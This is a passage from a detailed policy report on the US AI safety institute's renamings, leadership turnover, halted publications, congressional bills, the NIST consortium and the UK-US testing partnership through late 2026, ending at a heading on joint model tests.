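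This change left in place the national security testing that the institute's specialists had been hired to do. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that gave the renamed centre several new tasks, including evaluating frontier models for security risks and publishing assessments of Chinese ones. The old name might have made it harder for the institute to win work from an administration that disliked the word "safety". Still, one official had removed a third of the institute's stated mission in an afternoon, and companies or foreign governments that had planned their cooperation around the 2024 vision could do nothing about it.

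### April 2026: a director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. Published accounts agree on most of this but differ on the reason. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, wrote that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with the company.

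Outsiders might reasonably ask whether Burns, a former Anthropic employee, would go easy on the company when the institute tests its models. But the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for the companies that make them, as Christiano had, and an agency that excludes them will struggle to find a qualified director. If the hostility to Anthropic was the real reason, the White House was treating a technical post as part of a political quarrel.

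Chris Fall, who had run the energy department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as an interim one from the outset, which makes his departure look less like a second crisis. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. Raman was still acting head in November 2026.

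### June 2026: the reports stop

The centre's staff had been publishing assessments of models, as was usual at NIST. This let other researchers check the methods and gave the public information about AI models that did not come from the companies selling them.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Its main provision, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, required agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Hindustan Times reported that within about a week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

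The officials stopped the publications altogether. Some secrecy is justifiable, because a detailed report on a model that can break into a common type of network could help attackers before anyone has repaired the weakness. But an agency can usually withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest, as computer security researchers routinely do.

According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation, and complained that the order had assigned a new group work the centre was already doing. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The White House published a national security memorandum in the same week as the order, and its section on AI threats named security officials but not the centre. Less than two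 years earlier, Biden had given the institute a central role in government testing in a memorandum of the same kind.

OpenAI sided with the centre and publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, since developers may fear that security officials would delay releases, while NIST's testers would only comment on them. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down, whoever ran it.

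The centre kept testing privately, and the halt in publication was not quite complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the halt began, and in October Scale AI published the chemistry test it had made with the institute. But in August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

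### September 2026: "Super Intelligence"

The third name followed from Trump's order on federal terminology, which applied to the whole executive branch and was unrelated to the institute's work.

Other parts of the government made the same change. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026 but has kept its original publication date. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes and contracts would continue as before.

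The harm to the institute was therefore mostly confusion. In less than three years, its staff had used three names for it with foreign partners and AI companies, none of them chosen by Congress.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Information's source, a White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

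On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and it did not identify the office or say whether this was the same plan in a looser form. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Under an informal arrangement, the staff still work for NIST on paper, and the secretary of commerce still answers to Congress for what they do. In practice, the staff may take direction from someone else, whose instructions outsiders cannot easily trace. If a finding went unpublished, it would be hard to learn who had made that decision.

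The best argument for the move is that the institute has had little influence from where it is. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the centre, imposed export controls in 2026 on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The centre's staff appear to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, yet their evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre was also marginal to the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moving its staff closer to the people who make such decisions could give technical evidence more influence.

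Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that closeness might also bring money. The institute had been close to the White House from the start. Kelly was a presidential aide until her appointment, and the institute was probably most influential when the president's staff regarded it as their own project.

The critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that politics would shape judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, also objected that treating model safety as a national security matter invited secrecy and pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

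Some evidence supports the worry about secrecy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

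The record of 2026 also weakens the case that closeness would give the testers more influence. White House officials had already removed the centre's director, taken down its announcement and stopped its reports, and there is much less sign of its test results changing a White House decision. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, does not suggest a larger role for the centre either. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and the four leaders he named come from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, with none from the Commerce Department.

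A formal transfer with published terms would answer some of the objections. If the testers had a stated right to publish, and a duty to give their results to the officials deciding on a model, it would matter less which agency they worked for. But if a president set those terms, a later one could revoke them, as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### The bills that would give the institute a statute

For this reason both supporters and critics of the institute have looked to Congress. Congress can write an existing body into law, usually called "codifying" it, which gives the body a name, a purpose and duties that only another law can remove.

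The first attempts to authorise the institute by statute came in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, and that October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Congress did not do so, and when Trump took office the institute still rested on a decision by the commerce secretary.

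Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, both Democrats, and Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, introduced a new version of the act on 26 February 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would codify the centre and require NIST to develop red-teaming, cybersecurity toolkits and standards for detecting AI-made content. Federal science agencies would have to publish at least 20 datasets, and the government would have wider powers to hire technical experts. The United States would also form an alliance on AI standards with friendly countries, excluding China unless it met conditions on trade. The alliance provision could matter nearly as much to the partnership with Britain as the codification, since it would give cooperation with allies a basis in American law.

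The AI Security and Innovation Act, by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, is narrower and has advanced further in Congress. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and the money needs an appropriation every year, which is often smaller.

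Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Sources told Transformer that the obstacle was a House rule barring bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. Under the bill, the government would study whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more powers. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department, arguing that the Commerce Department's duty to promote business may conflict with a duty to find fault with companies' products.

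The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, contains a more ambitious plan. Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would then license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier developers, which would bring it closer to being a regulator than it has ever been. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

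The draft would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought this part was too broad, so its sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

None of these measures would fix every weakness. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre or rewriting its basic duties, but it would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the director. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would bring the budget only a little above what the centre had in 2026 with its loan. Codification would not make companies submit models for testing either. A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to open their models to the National Security Agency rather than the centre.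 Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in the House on 10 November.

All of these bills will expire if they have not passed when the current Congress ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. That legislation includes $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. After 3 January the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a House controlled by the Democrats, their opponents on state law.

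## The consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups

On 2 November 2023, the day after Harris and Raimondo announced the institute, NIST invited outside organisations to join a consortium to support the institute. NIST said it would rely heavily on industry and other interested groups to carry out Biden's order. The consortium still exists, but NIST has renamed it and rewritten the agreement its members sign.

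### How an organisation joined

NIST published the formal invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register. It asked each applicant for a letter of interest describing its role, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical resources it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out trade secrets because it would not treat the letters as confidential, and said it would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. The press notice gave a deadline of 2 December, but NIST accepted letters until 15 January 2024 and received more than 600.

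Successful applicants then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with NIST. Congress created these agreements in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with companies. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and data, but only the outside partner can contribute money, so a CRADA is neither a grant nor a purchase. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions, and the law lets the laboratory keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA could join under a different agreement.

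NIST sought expertise in 17 fields, including AI safety, fairness, red-teaming, economic analysis and psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities and traits). Members could also offer models, data, products, infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers and workshops.

In return, members could work with NIST's scientists and with each other, and have an early say in guidance that might affect them. NIST did not promise to use any member's product. Joining also did not oblige a developer to submit a model for testing, because the institute made separate agreements for that.

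NIST planned nine kinds of output, including benchmarks for harmful abilities, methods for red-teaming, test environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people understand and use AI. It also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

### The members and their working groups

Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, the day after she named the institute's first leaders. It had more than 200 members, and NIST described it as the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams so far.

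The first membership list (NIST, 2024) included all seven companies that had made the first voluntary commitments to the White House. About half of the members were companies, but many of these used AI rather than developing it. These companies included several large banks, the drug company Pfizer, the oil company BP, the tractor maker Deere and the Indiana seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

The other members included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and an aviation research institute at Wichita State University. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models, also joined. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, Queer in AI, the New York Public Library, and the state technology offices of California and Kansas were members too. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, had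 provisional membership.

This range suited the broad idea of AI safety that Harris had described in London. A library or seed company may know a good deal about how faulty software affects the people who use it, even if it is unlikely to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The members worked in five areas, which closely followed the tasks in Biden's order:

- managing the risks of generative AI, including the companion to NIST's risk framework;
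- synthetic content, meaning ways to label, trace and detect material made by AI;
- evaluating what models can do, especially abilities that could cause harm;
- red-teaming;
- the safety and security of the most capable models.

By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, and NIST had closed it to new applicants.

### What the groups produced

The members first met in person that month, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three pieces of work that members presented there. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they managed the risks of generative AI. The second was about testing whether models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, and covered assessing a model's abilities, working out who might misuse them and how, and designing the evaluations. The third was an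 assessment of safeguards for models that a company runs as a service for its customers.

This is the fullest public account of the consortium's work. NIST described the subjects but does not appear to have published the template, the research findings or the assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the quality of the work, and it is hard to tell how much of it NIST used in its guidance.

NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a companion to its risk framework, in July 2024. The profile is the best place to look for the consortium's contribution, because the consortium's first working group dealt with the same subject. NIST credits public feedback and its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open group of volunteers that it set up in the summer of 2023, before the consortium existed. A background passage mentions the consortium alongside the institute, but NIST does not credit it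 with any of the text. Officials may have used members' advice without saying so, and some organisations may have taken part in both groups, but the published record does not show what the consortium added.

Members also gave advice through channels open to everyone. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, 2024) set out suggestions from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that belonged to the consortium. That December the Frontier Model Forum (2024), another member, which represents several of the largest developers, offered what it called initial views in response to the institute's public request for advice on AI models trained on chemical or biological data. Anyone can compare these letters with what NIST later wrote, which is impossible with discussions inside a working group.

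### Companies helping to write their own tests

The consortium has an obvious conflict of interest. Crouse (2024) pointed out in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* that companies affected by the guidelines might also have input into them. A developer might favour a benchmark on which its own models look safe, or a procedure that smaller competitors can't afford. Its engineers may do this in good faith, by recommending the tests they already know how to run.

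The guidance was voluntary, but the reporting duty in Biden's order made the conflict of interest more serious in 2024. Companies in the red-teaming group could have helped design the tests whose results they would have to send to the government.

Raimondo defended the arrangement at the launch, saying the institute's work could not be done "in a bubble separate from industry", according to FedScoop. Locascio, then NIST's director, said in the agency's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing* that it had long worked with such mixed groups. She argued that an open process informed NIST's guidance and made organisations more willing to adopt it, citing the AI Risk Management Framework as a recent example.

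Locascio's argument is a good reason to consult companies, since they are free to ignore NIST's guidance and in 2024 most of the people who knew how to test a frontier model worked for the developers. It is a weaker reason to let companies discuss the tests in private. In the face recognition trials, by contrast, NIST's own staff ran the tests and published the results. The openness Locascio praised also lets outsiders see when a company is pushing for an easy test, but the consortium's working groups published much less than her argument implies.

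NIST states that it does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium, so a company can influence the methods but gets no grade or endorsement from taking part. Civil-society members could object to a method they thought too lenient, but only if they had the technical staff to follow the discussion.

### The rewritten agreement of 2025

In early March 2025, less than two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, NIST sent members a revised agreement. Wired revealed the changes in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped the labelling of synthetic content and the development of tools for authenticating content and tracking its origin, which together made up much of the second working group's subject.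 It had added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", as well as language about strengthening America's global position in AI.

The trade publication Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired reported only that NIST had removed the terms from its list of expected skills. Wired's account is probably more accurate, and Smith (2025) describes the change the same way. The agreement governed work with NIST, and members could still study fairness elsewhere.

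The new wording closely followed the president's. Smith traced the phrase about ideological bias to Trump's January 2025 order, which called for AI systems free of such bias and of "engineered social agendas". Human flourishing was also a theme of the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which The National (2026) quoted when it reported the consortium's later name change.

Smith called the change short-sighted. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output, which she considered a scientific question, not an ideological one. NIST's study of face recognition supports her view, because staff could measure bias as a difference in error rates between groups. Researchers can also test a chatbot for political bias, but they first have to agree on what a neutral answer would be, which is much harder than checking whether two photographs show the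 same person.

### The NIST AI Consortium

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, or NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* called the announcement the first news of the consortium in some time. In the Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) cited the 2020 statute on AI, Trump's order of January 2025 and his AI Action Plan, and no longer cited Biden's order.

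The notice describes the consortium's research as ongoing. But in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, officials expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including American-made systems. It set up six task groups:

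- The first drafts standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will pass to the private bodies that normally write them.
- An annotation group helps build tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- A group on evaluation methods identifies gaps in the science.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, on problems such as false statements, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack in language models.
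- A documentation group writes standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, restarted from the earlier consortium, shares methods for measurement and evaluation.

These subjects overlap with the institute's, but neither the May announcement nor the FAQs mention CAISI, as the institute was then called. NIST originally housed the consortium under the institute but now appears to treat it as a project of the whole agency.

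NIST changed its page for new applicants again in autumn 2026. By 20 October it was inviting organisations to help develop a measurement science for "super intelligence", in line with Trump's order on terminology. The new page omits seven of the original 17 fields of expertise: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. NIST added one field, security vulnerabilities. The page also omits the promise that the work will be open and transparent, and NIST says it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

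Members can say little in public about the consortium. According to the FAQs, the amended agreement allows them to make only one set statement about it, and NIST threatens "appropriate action" against those who go beyond it. They may repost only NIST's own announcements about the consortium, and they should send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Officials do not say whether the original agreement had a similar clause, but in 2024 NIST published members' own explanations of why they had joined. The restriction probably matters little to a bank or software company, but a civil-society group gets much of its influence from speaking in public.

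The membership has also shrunk. The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. EPIC, UnidosUS, the Free Software Foundation, Stanford, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the AI company Hugging Face were on the first list but are not on this one. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology remain, and the list now includes xAI, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

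NIST does not explain why the numbers fell. It sent the amendment only to original members whose agreements were still active, so some organisations may have let theirs lapse and others may not have signed the new terms. Some civil-society groups may have left in protest, but the banks probably did not.

The consortium was still accepting applications in late 2026, under the name NIST AI Consortium. NIST had not posted any results from the six new groups on its main pages about the consortium.

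## What the April 2024 memorandum commits the two governments to

On 1 April 2024, less than two months after naming the US institute's first director, Raimondo signed the memorandum establishing the partnership she had promised at Bletchley, and Donelan signed for Britain.

### The published text

Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a public note of roughly 300 words, "summarises key elements" of the agreement. Donelan's written statement of 16 April, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeats the note's list of activities almost word for word. The memorandum may contain further terms, for instance on handling secrets, that outsiders have not seen.

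The note sets five joint tasks for the institutes and one more for the governments, which concerns other countries. The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work", meaning each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results.

### Testing

The institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind the tests. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and report different scores, for example because one counts the best of ten answers while the other counts only the first, or because only one lets the model search the web or run code. If the institutes agree on such details, they can compare their results, and neither has to repeat all of the other's work.

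A common protocol that both institutes used would be the best evidence that the governments had kept this promise. But the note sets no date for one and doesn't specify how much of the method has to match, so a lenient reader could accept a few shared procedures as enough. Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches.

The second task is to perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This is the only promise with a number in it, and outsiders can easily check it. It was also the easiest to keep, because the institutes needed no special access and a single test of an old model would have been enough. They published their first joint results in November 2024, on a model that Anthropic had released the month before.

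### Research, information and staff

The institutes also intend to collaborate on technical research, for two purposes. The first is to advance international scientific knowledge of frontier models. A joint paper would contribute to this. The second is to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment", which probably means that the two governments should take similar approaches to AI's effects on people and institutions. That aim is too vague for anyone to say exactly when it has been met.

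The broadest promise is to share information across the whole range of the institutes' activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter because most of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer, under an agreement that may limit who sees it. If British testers found that such a model could break into hospital computers, but the company's contract confined the finding to the UK institute, the memorandum would not entitle them to tell their American colleagues. The two governments could keep the promise by regularly exchanging test results, but outsiders would find this hard to verify because much of the material is confidential.

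According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two bodies agreed to "share model access" as well as research findings, but the published note contains no promise to share access. The phrase may be shorthand for joint testing, since an institute that gets access to a model from a company cannot normally pass that access on.

The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges, so a few meetings on the subject would keep that promise even if no staff were exchanged. Here too, the publicity was firmer than the text. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* advertised "expert personnel exchanges" in a subheading, although the body of the release also used "explore".

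The UK institute did move some of its own work to America. In May 2024, when it had just over 30 staff in London, it announced an office in San Francisco. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the office was meant to strengthen relations with the US institute and with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. San Francisco is close to those companies but far from NIST's headquarters in Maryland.

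### Other governments

The governments use their firmest language about other countries, saying they "remain committed", separately and together, to developing similar partnerships with them. They also intend to work with other governments on international standards for testing and using frontier models. Donelan told Parliament that they would pursue this through existing international meetings, including the Seoul summit that May.

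Britain has the clearer record of forming partnerships with other countries. It agreed one with Canada in May 2024, and the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes another, under which the UK institute will work with an Australian one that was still being set up. Britain also coordinates an international network of such institutes. However, the phrase "remain committed" suggests the two governments were already pursuing partnerships, so it is hard to tell how much the memorandum contributed.

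### Legal status

The published note does not mention legal force, but its language strongly suggests that the memorandum is not binding. British officials usually reserve words such as "shall" and "undertake" for treaties, and use "will" or "intend" in memorandums. A treaty that needs ratifying normally goes before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratification. Donelan told Parliament about this memorandum two weeks after signing it, and the two governments had said that it would take effect immediately.

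The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is more explicit, stating that it is voluntary and not legally binding. The full text of the 2024 memorandum may have a similar sentence. Either way, a government that ignored the agreement would be breaking a political promise, and the other could complain but almost certainly could not sue.

The published note also leaves out most of what a lawyer would look for in a contract:

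- **Companies.** No developer has any duty under the memorandum. The two governments could not have created one between themselves, since each would have needed a law of its own.
- **Access to models.** Neither institute has a right to any unreleased model, or to one that the other is testing.
- **Disputes.** There is no procedure for settling a disagreement.
- **Money.** Neither government promises to spend anything, and presumably each pays its own costs.
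- **Confidentiality.** Apart from the reference to laws and contracts, there are no rules on how one institute must protect what it learns from the other.
- **Duration and ending.** There is no expiry date, review or notice period, so either government could probably stop cooperating whenever it liked.

The lack of guaranteed access has had the most serious consequences, because the UK institute relies on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. The published note contained no terms that would have prevented this.

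### What the ministers said it was for

Raimondo said the partnership would speed up both institutes' work on "the full spectrum of risks" to national security and to wider society. She expected it to produce a better understanding of AI systems, more reliable evaluations and more rigorous guidance. The emphasis on guidance fits NIST, which has always written more guidance than the UK institute.

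Donelan presented the memorandum as a way to follow through on Bletchley and prepare for the next generation of models. In an interview with TIME on the day of the signing, she said it "formalizes" cooperation that the governments had announced when they set up their institutes. She said the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they built their institute, because Britain's was fully functioning. This was a fair description at the time, but Britain also needed American help, because almost all the leading developers were in the United States.

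Reuters interviewed both ministers together, and according to its report in Insurance Journal (2024), Donelan called the memorandum "the first agreement of its kind anywhere in the world". The British government had listed a partnership with Singapore five months earlier, so the claim probably depends on what counts as the same kind of agreement.

The most ambitious comparison came from the *Financial Times*, which likened the partnership to the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the British and American agencies that intercept and decode communications. The two agencies have worked together closely since the Second World War. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Donelan had told the newspaper the new partnership was modelled on theirs. But in the copy of the article that Gamecytus (2024) reprinted, the comparison is in the newspaper's own words, not in a quotation from her.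 It may well have come from her or her officials, but it is not safe to quote her as having said it.

The comparison with GCHQ and the NSA is apt in some ways, since in both cases two technical agencies exchange methods and people, and the public learns little about the results. But GCHQ and the NSA have far more to exchange. Under their 1946 agreement, which the two governments kept secret until 2010, each agency shares what it intercepts and decodes, with agreed exceptions. The agencies collect that material themselves and can decide what to do with it. The AI institutes mostly work on models that belong to companies, so a developer can restrict what one institute passes to the other. The institutes also had no comparable record of working together, and the *Financial Times* described the US institute as "yet to begin its work".

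### Reservations in 2024

When the agreement was signed, TIME questioned whether the partners were equal, since Britain had committed £100 million to its institute and the much larger United States only $10 million. Donelan replied that the American figure left out expertise elsewhere in the government. This was partly true, as the TRAINS taskforce later showed, but experts in other agencies could not replace a permanent staff.

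TIME also questioned the reliance on voluntary cooperation. The British government had decided not to legislate on frontier AI. Donelan said it would be wrong to rush, because a law might slow the industry's growth or soon be out of date. Peter Kyle, her Labour opponent, had repeatedly said that a Labour government would require companies to share the results of their safety tests. Labour won the election in July 2024 and Kyle became technology secretary, but more than two years later the UK institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

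Before the Bletchley summit, trade unions and campaign groups complained in an open letter to Sunak that he was giving technology companies too much influence and neglecting the harm AI was already doing to workers and the public. The memorandum gave them little reassurance. The "full spectrum" of risks Raimondo referred to could include such harm, but the published list of activities names no particular risk and focuses on advanced models.

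### The technology deal of September 2025

The two governments next put the institutes' partnership in writing on 18 September 2025, when they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit to Britain. By then, both countries had new governments and both institutes had been renamed. The deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, is also a memorandum of understanding, but this time the full text is public. The White House published it as the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

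One clause sets out the governments' intention to advance the partnership between the institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The White House announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. A comparison of the two documents supports "refocuses" better than "strengthens".

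| Subject | Published note on the 2024 memorandum | Technology deal of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Secure AI innovation |
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluations; at least one joint test | Best practices in measurement and standards for AI models; no joint test |
| Research | Joint technical research on safety | Better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
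| Information | Sharing across all activities, within laws and contracts | No promise specific to the institutes |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
| Legal force | Not stated | No legally binding obligations |
| Money | Not stated | No commitment to spend |
| Ending | Not stated | Written notice; 180 days if the two sides cannot agree a date |

The deal's language on staff is firmer than the 2024 memorandum's, and its terms are much clearer. The governments also planned a ministerial working group and yearly reviews, neither of which appears in the memorandum. But they left out the joint test, the memorandum's most concrete promise, and shifted the aim from safety towards helping companies sell AI. Other items in the same list promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models.

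### Whether the deal operates

The technology deal depends on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. It "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" in carrying out that agreement. The text does not define substantive progress, which in practice let Washington decide whether there had been enough.

In December 2025 the Trump administration suspended the deal. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that British officials blamed American demands for concessions in unrelated areas of trade. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods,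 among other issues unrelated to AI testing.

Work restarted cautiously in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear energy. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not advancing. In October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as still partial. The two governments had not settled their differences over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and some companies had abandoned investments linked to the deal. The clause on the institutes dates from September 2025, but there is little sign that the two governments have put it into effect.

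### The memorandum in late 2026

Suspending the technology deal did not cancel the 2024 memorandum, because the governments had written into the deal that it would not affect their existing agreements. Neither government appears to have withdrawn from the memorandum or replaced it. In January 2026, the UK government's page for the memorandum was still dated 2 April 2024 and showed no updates.

A minister's answer in the House of Lords that March also suggests that some formal arrangement survived. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the UK institute "has agreements in place" with its American counterpart, Singapore's institute and others, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a republished copy of the exchange. She did not name the 2024 memorandum and may have meant a newer, unpublished agreement. Still, the memorandum is most likely in effect, although both governments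 have since stopped using the institute names it contains.

Britain has updated its agreement with Canada more openly. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, recommits the two countries' institutes to working together. It provides for regular exchanges on new capabilities and testing methods. The two governments will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries the longer text.

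The newest AI partnership between the UK and the US is military. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will work together on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure. It describes no role for the AI institutes.

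## The joint tests the two institutes carried out

By the end of 2024 the two institutes had published results from three joint exercises. In two of them, they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the developers released the models. In the other exercise, they worked with staff from Singapore's AI safety institute to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. The developers have since replaced all three models several times, but the tests remain the most detailed public record of what the partnership did.

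The cooperation began in June 2024, when the UK institute tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the US institute, according to Anthropic's model card, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In that account, only the UK institute did any testing. In August the US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST announced that it would give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the UK institute. By October both institutes had access to the same unreleased model.

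### Two models before release

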